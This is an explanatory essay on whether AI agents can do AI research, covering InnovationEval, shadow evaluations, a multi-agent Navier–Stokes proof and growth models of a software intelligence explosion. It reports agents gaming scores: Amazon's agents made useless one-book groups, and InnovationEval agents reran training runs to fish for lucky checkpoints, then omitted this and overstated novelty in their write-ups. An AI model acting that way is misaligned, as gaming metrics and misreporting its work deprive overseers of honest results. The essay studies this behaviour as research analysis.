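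Even an agent that follows the rules can climb towards something useless. Amazon's grouping agents found they could raise their score by creating many more groups, until some of the smallest contained only one book. Such a group is perfectly uniform, but it does not help a customer looking for similar books. The agents could not alter the code that calculated the score, but this did not prevent the problem because they were maximising the score as the engineers had defined it. The engineers had to notice the problem themselves, limit how finely the agents could divide the books and add another measure of whether the groups were useful.

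## Can AI agents find a new method?

An agent that keeps each change that raises its score needs someone else to choose that score. To find a new method, a researcher usually also has to decide which ideas to test, what would count as evidence and when to give up. In two 2026 studies of AI research, agents made these decisions badly. But in September 2026, about 10,000 agents solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics in 88 hours. They had a stronger model and a far larger budget, and they worked in a field where a computer can check a finished answer.

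### An invention the models had never seen

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) presents early results from InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had to invent a technique for post-training, the stage that improves a language model after it has learned to predict text. The technique had to beat a strong existing method. Each agent had 3,000 GPU-hours, equal to one GPU running for 125 days, and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their gains with those from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention that neither model had seen.

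In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem and learns from a single score, such as whether its program passed a test. The score doesn't show which part of the program was wrong. SDPO uses the model as its own teacher by giving it feedback on its attempt, such as an error message, and having it recalculate the probability of each word in its answer. Training then adjusts the model to produce these improved probabilities without the feedback. If one line crashed the program, the correction falls mainly on that line.

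SDPO was not a very large step. Researchers had long used distillation, which trains one model to imitate another's predictions. The new part was to train a model to imitate the predictions the same model makes when given feedback. The agents also didn't have to find SDPO itself, since any technique with a similar gain would have counted.

Neither agent came close to matching SDPO's gain. On a generous reading, Sol's technique achieved 35% of it, but also made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times and left out gains that broke the rules, the figure fell to 15%. Even that seems to have come from copying methods Sol already knew. Fable 5's technique gave no real improvement.

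Both agents had made their results look better by repeating almost identical training runs until chance produced a higher score. Their records show that both knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (a checkpoint is a saved version of a model). In their final write-ups, Fable 5 mentioned its reruns only in passing and Sol did not mention its own. Both also exaggerated how new the techniques were.

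This is a hard test, because Epoch AI picked a human project that had succeeded. Many researchers try to improve post-training and fail, and nobody gave a group of them the same task and budget for comparison. The test also covers only one invention, so the 15% doesn't measure how inventive the models are in general.

### When the models already knew the answer

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, were probably trained on the SDPO paper but still failed to match SDPO. Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO, which it did not mention in its write-up, although it had searched the starting code for "SDPO". Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO and gave up after several experiments went badly. It then presented a different change as its main new idea, but that change contributed little to its score.

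Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the original paper, and the result still fell short of the published one, so a lack of ideas can't be the whole explanation. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out an idea is also a bottleneck. Fable 5.1 abandoned a method that works, which suggests a third problem. It may have made a mistake in its code and then taken the bad results as evidence against the method.

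### Two research questions without a score

InnovationEval gave the agents a number to improve, but much research has no such number. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on that kind of research. The test used the main questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. An agent wrote a paper on each question, and the original paper's authors then reviewed it. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

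The first question was whether researchers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control each one by changing the model's parameters. The second concerned TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, such as hospital records. The agent had to design an alarm that, without access to the correct answers, goes off when TabPFN's accuracy drops on new data but stays silent when the data changes in harmless ways.

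Both agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 through OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a model use a computer. They had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional credit for GPUs, and internet access.

| | Personality traits | TabPFN alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Original authors' score (out of 6) | 2, "Reject" | 1, "Strong Reject" |
| Share of model budget used | just over a third | about 40% |
| Works cited by the agent | 16 | 36 |
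| Works cited by the human authors | 52 | 69 |

The agents did the engineering well. They repaired faulty GPU machines and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no help. Nine of the eleven colleagues whom Kirgis et al. had surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The original authors also found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early ones, but the agents had trouble choosing between those ideas.

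### An early retreat

Each agent began with its most ambitious idea, tested it on a small or artificial dataset and dropped it when the result was poor. It then did the same with less ambitious ideas. David Africa, one of the human authors, noticed that each agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

Failing a small test is a bad reason to drop an idea, because small tests often miss real effects. Suppose a test detects a real effect 30% of the time. An agent that gives each idea one such test will discard a good idea 70% of the time, and three good ideas in a row about 34% of the time (0.7³). If the agent starts with its most ambitious idea, it will tend to discard it and settle on a less interesting one.

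The agent studying personality traits had planned 42 hours of exploration but chose its approach after five. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches in 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then changed its goal and wrote a paper arguing that no alarm based on the model's inner workings could beat simpler methods. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

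Kirgis and colleagues had tried to prevent this after seeing agents rush in earlier trials. They told the agents to explore for 48 hours before writing, unless a second agent judged that they had done enough, but the agents still settled early.

After that, the agents made only small changes. An AI reviewer read each draft and never recommended acceptance over about fifteen rounds of revision. It raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but listed them among minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They could have tried a kind of random restart by starting a fresh agent that knew nothing of the failed approach, but they rarely did. The personality agent tried a new method only after they got a 24-hour extension, and that method failed.

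This looks like a search stuck near a local peak, where each step is a small edit to a draft. But the agents weren't strict hill climbers, since they had given up several better starting points before they began to climb. That choice, made on little evidence, was the main cause of their poor results.

Unlike the agents in InnovationEval, these agents did not inflate their results. Kirgis and colleagues found that the agents honestly gave up claims that would have made a more exciting paper. This may be because the agents had no single score to maximise.

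### How much can two papers show?

Two papers are far too few to estimate how often agents fail at open-ended research. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written them, and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. This probably didn't decide the outcome, because both papers had more basic faults. They exceeded the conference's page limit, for example, which alone would have ruled them out.

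The set-up may have held the agents back. A fault in OpenClaw forced the session to restart 14 times in one run and five times in the other, and the agent lost some of its working memory each time. The instructions also required a paper, so an agent with no good result could not just report that it had failed. This may have pushed the TabPFN agent towards its negative claim.

To test whether OpenClaw had caused the poor results, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool. The new agent did better in using data that had changed in the real world, but it again ran weak experiments and contributed nothing new. It also made the opposite mistake with its budget, spending all $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left.

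The team did not test Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in advanced AI research. That limit may also have lowered Fable 5's result in InnovationEval, though Sol did poorly there too. Some members of the team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, and they acknowledge that this could have affected how they designed the study and interpreted the results.

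Part of their evidence is already out of date. They cited a test in which leading models failed to get better at a complex board game even after 30 attempts. Ou found in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 improve substantially over ten attempts at the same game. Newer models may also be better at learning from repeated criticism, which the agents in the shadow evaluations failed to do.

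### Ten thousand agents and one proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute, is to determine whether a smooth flow can break down so that the equations give infinite speeds. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that it can. In the proof, a fluid that starts at rest, under a smooth outside force, forms a vortex that spirals inwards, stretches and speeds up without limit in a finite time. A version written in Lean, a programming language for checking proofs, passed the check, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026).

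OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives an outline of the search:

1. On 1 September, OpenAI staff set groups of agents to work on every open Millennium problem and a few others. The agents ran on an unreleased model, could execute code and could read a stored copy of the internet.
2. Different groups received different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem. Some tried to prove that flows stay smooth, and others that they can break down.
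3. Nearly 100 agents solved an easier problem in about 50 hours. They showed that the Euler equations, which leave out a fluid's internal friction, can break down without an outside force.
4. Staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution.
5. The groups tried a variety of approaches. After a while, staff used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and passed them on to others.

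The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents and finished 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it. Work on Navier–Stokes alone produced 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars". That is perhaps a thousand times the budget of either study of AI research.

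The agents worked in separate groups before sharing ideas, an approach that helps simulated scientists. The Euler result was a stepping stone that was easy to recognise, because mathematicians already saw that problem as a step towards Navier–Stokes. But OpenAI has described only one such search, so we can't tell whether 10,000 agents in separate groups did better than the same model would have with a simpler plan. People also made some of the most important choices, including which easier problems to try and when to abandon the other Millennium problems.

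### Did the search begin from someone else's method?

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had worked on related problems for almost a year with Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic but collaborated privately. They used Claude and Codex heavily. In August they proved that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth outside force. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI heard about their progress and then used the same method on the full Navier–Stokes problem.

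OpenAI agrees that a rumour prompted its effort, and says it later realised the rumour was about Buckmaster and Alpöge. It denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before the pair published it. The OpenAI mathematician Sébastien Bubeck said the company's model had solved the Euler problem by completely different means. However, Scientific American reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's.

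Buckmaster also asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on the drafts that he and Alpöge had put into Codex. OpenAI says this is unlikely, but it "cannot rule out" that anonymised data from their use of its products helped to improve its models. The agents' messages might show how they arrived at the method, but not what the model had learned in training.

The answer matters a great deal for credit, but less for what the proof shows about search. Before either team began, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed the approach of using an outside force to produce the breakdown. The agents could read published mathematics, and the version of the official problem they solved allows a smooth force. So even on OpenAI's account, the agents extended an existing line of work. If they also had help from the pair's unpublished work, they contributed less on their own.

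Even the rumour may have helped, because a search seems more worthwhile once people believe there is something to find. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) compares this to computer security, where hearing that a program has a flaw can be enough for someone to set agents looking for it.

### What it costs to check a step

The cases differ in how cheaply and reliably an agent could find out whether it had made progress.

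| Case | How agents checked their work | Cost | Reliability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy's training loop | Loss after a short training run | Five minutes on one GPU | Good, apart from lucky runs | 20 improvements in two days |
| InnovationEval | Score after post-training | Part of a 3,000 GPU-hour budget | Fair, but open to lucky reruns | At most 15% of the human gain |
| Shadow evaluations | An AI reviewer's opinion | Low, but days of work for a human expert | Unknown | Two rejected papers |
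| Navier–Stokes | Mathematical argument, then Lean | 17 hours to write and check the finished proof in Lean | Very high for a finished proof | Problem solved |

The AI reviewer correctly rejected both papers, but both were bad, so this doesn't show whether it would accept a good one. The agents also consulted outside AI reviewers and gave too much weight to the most lenient one when it recommended accepting early drafts. Local search can't make much progress without a reliable way to tell whether a change is an improvement.

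A proof checker can confirm that an argument is complete, but it can't measure how promising an incomplete one is. A similar problem arose in the grid puzzle from Ellis and Castro's experiments, where 120,000 programs all scored zero, so no search could build on them. Mathematicians avoid this problem by splitting their work into smaller results that they can prove separately. An agent can use a proved result without checking whether it was luck, whereas the result of an experiment on a small model may not hold for a large one.

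Easy checking also helps during training, before the search starts. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster recent progress mainly in programming and mathematics, and notes that developers can train models on such tasks because a computer can mark the answers. The agents that worked on Navier–Stokes may therefore have been better at mathematics than the other agents were at AI research, as well as better able to check their work.

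More checks don't help if agents fail to use them. In *Inverse Rubric Optimization*, Girit, Shor and colleagues (2026) asked agents to work out a judge's hidden preferences from a limited number of scores. Agents generally did better when they could ask for more scores, but they left some of their resources unused. Fable 5 was the best model when scores were scarce, but it gained nothing from the largest allowance.

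Checking is only one of the differences between these cases, so they can't show how much of the result it explains. A fairer comparison would use the same model and budget on two problems of similar difficulty, one with a reliable check and one without.

### Search, judgement or execution?

The agents may have failed because local search can't reach new methods, because they judged their ideas badly, or because they carried them out badly. Testing each explanation would take a different experiment.

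Researchers can test execution by giving an agent a method that works and checking whether it gets the published result. In InnovationEval, agents given such methods fell short. Inherent's *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) describes a broader test with 310 tasks, in which agents had to reproduce a graph from a research paper without seeing the graph. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had plenty of room to improve, and both did worse than Faraday, a much smaller model that Inherent had trained on such tasks and that could call on coding agents. Agents do therefore execute methods poorly, but training can reduce the problem.

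Judgement is harder to isolate. Experts could properly test the ideas that the agents discarded in the shadow evaluations. If several worked, the agents had found good ideas but given up on them too soon. In another experiment, an expert could decide only when an agent should continue or start again, without suggesting any ideas. A large improvement would suggest that poor judgement had limited the agent's results, as the critic's success at Amazon already does to some extent. This second experiment could also help settle a disagreement among Kirgis and colleagues about whether their agents lacked creativity or had become locked into an early view.

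I think poor judgement explains most of the failure in the shadow evaluations and poor execution explains more of it in InnovationEval. Neither study gives much evidence against local search itself. SDPO combined familiar parts, and the Navier–Stokes proof built on an existing approach and a solution to an easier problem.

Researchers could test directly whether local search could have found SDPO by copying what Weinreich and colleagues did with the antibiotic-resistance enzyme. They would split SDPO into its separate changes, build every intermediate version and measure each one. If some path improved the score at every step, a local search that ran long enough could have found the method, and the agents' failure must have had another cause. If every path first made the score worse, an agent would need to make several changes at once or keep working on an idea that seemed to be failing.

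## What this implies for the speed of AI progress

AI agents could speed up AI research by making and testing ordinary improvements faster, even if they invent nothing radically new. If the improved AI then does the next round of research, progress might keep accelerating without matching growth in hardware, which forecasters call a software intelligence explosion. Whether this happens depends more on how quickly improvements become harder to find, and how much computing power it takes to test them, than on the size of each improvement.

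### The 2008 debate

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated in a series of blog posts whether an AI could improve itself fast enough to overtake everyone else. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) reprints the posts.

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, which uses its own tools to build better tools, keeps them secret and plans to go on until it can dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw early that computers could help people build better computer tools and organised a team around that idea. In 1968 the team showed the public the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But its tools did not make it radically more productive, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thought the team fell short because useful tools need "thousands of small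 insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Hanson also looked at older transitions, in which humans displaced chimps, farmers displaced hunters and industry displaced farming. He thought farming and industry left smaller gaps between winners and losers than the origin of life did, mainly because competitors could copy each other's knowledge.

Yudkowsky replied that these transitions are a poor guide because the search process hardly changed during them. In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, he describes evolution and human thought as searches for rare good designs. Evolution improved cats and beavers but almost never improved mutation and selection themselves, though sexual reproduction was one exception. Scientists have improved their theories, but with the same kind of brain as the first farmers. Yudkowsky compares this to a search that leaps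 from island to island while "the jumper doesn't change its legs". An AI that could redesign itself would change the search process as well.

The two men agreed that evolution is a local search. Yudkowsky (2013) writes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that natural selection builds complicated organs along a "gradual, blind, locally hill-climbing pathway". They disagreed about whether a few insights could make a searcher much better, or whether that also takes thousands of small insights.

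The history of training methods mostly supports Hanson's view. The speedrun's gains were numerous and often borrowed from elsewhere, and the largest estimated gains for big models appeared only as computing budgets grew, whereas Yudkowsky had expected AI to be "mostly about algorithms rather than lots of hardware". However, Hanson's argument is weaker if one company can run a million copies of an AI researcher, because the company then has its own large community of tool builders.

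### Did human intelligence leap?

Yudkowsky's 2013 report compares self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron releases fewer than one new neutron on average, the reaction dies out. If each releases more than one, the reaction grows, and with a high enough number it explodes. The corresponding question for AI is how much further improvement each improvement makes possible.

Yudkowsky cites the brains of human ancestors, which grew at a steady or rising pace, as evidence that the returns could stay high. If better brains had become exponentially harder to find, he argues, evolution should have slowed down. Stronger selection for intelligence could have hidden only part of that slowdown. A mutation with a fitness advantage of s has only about a 2s chance of spreading through the population, so evolution would have nearly stopped if the benefits of new mutations had become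 tiny.

But brain size is a loose measure of the ability to invent things, and Lenski's bacteria show the opposite pattern, with fitness gains that keep shrinking. The bacteria live in nearly constant conditions, whereas human ancestors competed with each other in a changing world. Neither case is similar enough to AI research to be a reliable guide to its speed.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, disputes the related argument that AI will suddenly leap ahead because humans did. Pope attributes the human leap to culture. A brain that makes two small updates a second makes about 1.2 billion in 20 years, while evolution takes one step per generation. In other animals, nearly all of that learning is lost when the individual dies. If human culture preserves even 1/10,000 of it, culture accumulates knowledge about 100,000 times faster than evolution does.

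AI developers do not delete billions of steps of learning for every step they keep, so they cannot make a sudden gain of that size by keeping what they now discard. This is a good reason not to expect AI to make a leap like the human one. AI could still progress quickly in other ways. Pope names two, AI systems that do AI research and AI systems that seek out their own training data, and expects both to be less abrupt than the human transition.

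### When better software does the research

A simple growth model makes the argument more precise. Let A be the level of software, meaning how much AI work a given set of chips can do, and let R be the amount of research effort. The proportional growth rate of A is

c × R^λ × A^(−β),

where c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps, and is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find as the software gets better.

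With a fixed number of human researchers, growth slows whenever β is above zero. But if AI does the research, better software gets more research from the same chips, so R rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then c × A^(λ−β), which increases over time only if λ is greater than β. The table shows what happens if the first doubling of A takes one year.

| λ | β | Each new doubling takes | Time for ten doublings |
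|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 13% less time than the last | 5.8 years |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | the same time | 10 years |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 15% more time than the last | 20 years |

Ten doublings make the software about 1,000 times as efficient. In the top row, infinitely many doublings would fit into 7.7 years, so the model must stop being accurate before then.

Yudkowsky thinks λ is low for human scientists, because adding more of them seems to speed up science very little. His example is a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat a "World Team" of thousands of voters. Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's online discussions, which weakens the example. The team played much better than its best individual members, but its members could not copy a good player's skill or state of mind. AI systems can make such copies, but copies of one model may also have the same ideas,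 as Anthropic's agents did when they were free to choose their own research directions.

### How the landscape affects β

β depends on the shape of the landscape that researchers are searching. On a random landscape, the number of trials needed to find the next improvement doubles with each step. If each improvement multiplies A by m, then β is ln 2 / ln m. For gains of 15%, the average in the early speedrun, β would be about 5. Since λ is at most about 1, growth could accelerate only if each improvement more than doubled A.

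Lenski's power law fits the model exactly if fitness takes the place of A and search effort stays constant. Fitness grows as (1 + bt)^a, so β is 1/a, or about 10.5. If β were this high in AI research, an intelligence explosion would be impossible.

The speedrun gives a very different estimate. The work needed for a 1% improvement stayed about the same throughout the later records, which would make β close to zero. The true value is probably higher, because the contributors were also getting better at finding ideas. It may be higher still for AI research in general, which has no fixed small model to tune. These estimates vary so much that describing AI research as local search tells us little about its speed.

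Small improvements can add up to a large one. A thousand improvements of 1% each multiply to a factor of about 21,000, and a faster searcher could find them sooner. A better model may also find obvious improvements to a program that another model cannot improve. If each generation of AI finds new neighbours in this way, improvements become scarce more slowly than they would for a searcher that never changes. This is a modest version of Yudkowsky's jumper with new legs, in which every step can still be small.

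### Is technology a maze?

Telescopic Turnip applies Kaznatcheev's picture of evolution as a maze to technology and contrasts lasers with neural networks. Physicists went from quantum theory to stimulated emission, then to the maser (a microwave version of the laser) and finally the laser, with each step following from the one before. Neural networks needed cheap graphics chips, which existed because people liked video games. Telescopic Turnip suggests that planning works well for technologies like the laser, while those like neural networks need many people trying small changes without a grand plan.

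On Kaznatcheev's hard landscapes, the next improvement is always easy to find, but the climb takes an enormous number of them. The essay wrongly attributes the difficulty to a narrow path, where the share of useful changes shrinks exponentially as the number of traits grows. The difference matters for AI because 10,000 agents can search for rare changes in parallel, but extra agents help much less when the changes have to come in order. In Kaznatcheev's construction for steepest ascent, each added pair of sites roughly doubles the length of the climb, so a climber that is 1,000 times faster can handle only about 20 more sites in the same time.

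A searcher that understood the whole landscape could often take a much shorter route, which is the best argument for Yudkowsky's view that a mind can do what evolution cannot. But someone has to learn the landscape first, which in AI research usually means running experiments.

The essay also overstates the contrast between the laser and neural networks. Charles Townes built the first maser with microwave techniques from radar, which he had worked on during the Second World War. The laser's path also depended on outside events, and it looks direct partly because we know where it led. The essay is more convincing about neural networks. Automated AI research in 1990 could have improved training methods, but it would not have created millions of customers for graphics chips. Progress may again depend on something that AI researchers, human or artificial, do not control.

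### When every idea needs a test

An AI that thinks 100 times faster still has to wait for a model to train. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* states the objection that machine learning is an empirical field, so researchers have to run experiments, which take computing power.

Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, shows how much this could limit progress. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest does not change, the whole job becomes

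1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. Suppose AI does 80% of research work 100 times faster, but the other 20% is waiting for experiments. Research as a whole becomes 1/(0.2 + 0.008), or about 4.8 times faster. Even infinitely fast AI would only make it 5 times faster.

The law assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work, which they probably wouldn't. If thinking became very cheap, they would do more of it before each experiment. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a more flexible model by Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to

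labour^0.55 × compute^0.45.

In this case, 100 times as much labour with the same computing power makes progress 12.6 times faster. The speed-up has no fixed limit, but each further gain takes a larger increase in labour.

A shortage of computing also makes an explosion less likely in the growth model. If AI increases only labour, an explosion requires 0.55λ, rather than λ, to exceed β. By one rough estimate, OpenAI's research computing grew 3.7-fold a year from 2022 to 2025, its staff 2.3-fold and the efficiency of training software 3-fold. If computing counts for two-thirds of research effort, total effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. Steady growth then implies that λ/β is ln 3 / ln 3.2, or about 0.95, just below the threshold of 1. With computing held fixed, the ratio is only a third of that, far below the threshold. Estimates of λ/β that use the number of published papers to measure effort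 tend to be above 1. But all these figures are very uncertain, partly because companies also use ideas from outside.

The best reply is that researchers with better judgement need fewer and smaller experiments. In Karpathy's two-day run, about 680 of 700 experiments did not help. An agent that could have predicted half of those failures would have found the same 20 improvements in 360 experiments, nearly doubling its pace on the same hardware. Small experiments can also be informative. Pope notes that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute.

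Yudkowsky similarly suggests that, in science generally, smarter scientists could learn more from existing data. He also observes that most laboratories close at night, so instrument time cannot be what limits them, whereas telescopes and particle accelerators are in constant use. AI companies are more like observatories, since their chips run all night. They have a strong reason to choose experiments well, but less unused capacity than most laboratories.

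So far, agents have been worst at the kind of judgement this reply relies on. In the two attempts at open-ended research, they abandoned promising ideas after one weak test. Some methods look useless on small models but help on large ones, and even researchers with good judgement cannot always tell these from methods that never help. Forethought nevertheless thinks there is a good chance that limited computing power would not slow a software intelligence explosion until its late stages, because labour may replace computing power more easily in AI research than in other industries.

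### Has the acceleration begun?

In 2026 METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research, using internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

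METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it. METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that Anthropic redacted that analysis too.

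If AI did double the overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers much more, as *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains. Capabilities depend on software and training compute, so doubling the pace through software alone requires software to improve two to three times as fast. If labour and experiments are equally important, labour has to rise by the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, raises this to perhaps ten times because the easier ideas are found first. Anthropic's staff informally reported a 12-fold speed-up.

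Tadepalli thinks this gives AI too much credit. If researchers had more ideas to test, Anthropic would have bought more computing for experiments, and that would explain part of the acceleration. In Greenblatt's model, making software progress 2.5 times as fast takes 5.3 times the labour if computing stays the same, but only 3 times if computing doubles. Tadepalli estimates that AI's share falls below 50% once extra computing counts separately. AI may deserve some credit for the extra computing too, because it made more experiments worth running, but progress that needs more chips is not a software-only explosion.

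A doubling does not show that λ exceeds β either. A single large increase in research effort speeds up progress for a while even if β is high, but the effect fades as ideas become scarcer. If the pace kept rising while the supply of computing grew no faster than before, that would be evidence for a self-sustaining loop.

### What forecasters expect

In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (2026), who worked on the tests of open-ended research, doubt that hill climbing on tasks with clear scores will lead to explosive progress. They expect it to bring quick gains on narrow goals such as efficiency. They also warn that new bottlenecks may appear once the present ones are gone. For example, few people saw electricity as a problem for data centres until companies began spending hundreds of billions of dollars on building them.

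The exception for efficiency is large. More efficient software lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, which is how the loop in the growth model works. But if those researchers all abandon good ideas too early, a thousand of them may do little better than ten.

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in 2026, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He changed his mind mainly because AI progressed so quickly in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, so a machine that only proves theorems does just part of their job. Patel thinks AI companies mostly want a training recipe that works, whether or not anyone understands it, so persistent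 search by agents who know every nearby field should be even more valuable to them than to mathematicians.

That argument about what the companies want is good, but it leaves out how they find out whether a recipe works, which is harder than checking a proof. One critic, Cindy Wu, told Patel that most of the difficulty lies in defining a score that agents can raise without gaming it. For example, Amazon's agents raised their score by making groups that were useless to customers.

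Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, argues that AI research already has good ways to score progress. One is how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and another could be how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, also compared text collections and network designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs did. The data improved mainly through filtering text and generating artificial text, which AI researchers can do without expert knowledge of other fields. This suggests that agents could take over much of the work. It is weaker evidence about subjects where the useful data must still be collected from the physical world.

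Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is less convinced that software can keep improving itself for long with fixed computing and data. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gives a 10% to 20% chance that software will improve itself this way by many orders of magnitude within three years. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gives a more than 50% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029, and thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027.

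These are personal judgements, and nobody has derived them from measured values of λ and β. The disagreement is also smaller than it looks from the dates, since even Erdil thinks there is a real chance of an explosion within a few years.

### Experiments that could narrow the range

Several proposed experiments would measure quantities that forecasters now have to guess. One would randomly assign computing budgets to research teams and compare how much each team improves the same model. If teams with a tenth of the computing made nearly as much progress, then computing for experiments would be only a weak bottleneck. Another would take methods that worked in small training runs and test all of them in large ones, to measure how often the success carries over. A third would separate the gains from better data from the gains from better algorithms, as Patel and Han began to do.

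The same approach could measure λ. Researchers could give groups of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents the same problem and the same total compute for experiments, and see how much the extra agents add. Repeating this after each round of improvements would show how quickly further gains get harder, which is what β measures.

Kapoor and Narayanan plan to repeat their tests of open-ended research regularly, which would show whether the agents' judgement is improving. The large-scale experiments are harder to arrange, because only a few companies have enough chips to run them. Those companies may also keep the results to themselves. Anthropic said it made its redactions to protect information that could help other AI developers, and a good estimate of how much computing a discovery takes could help them too.
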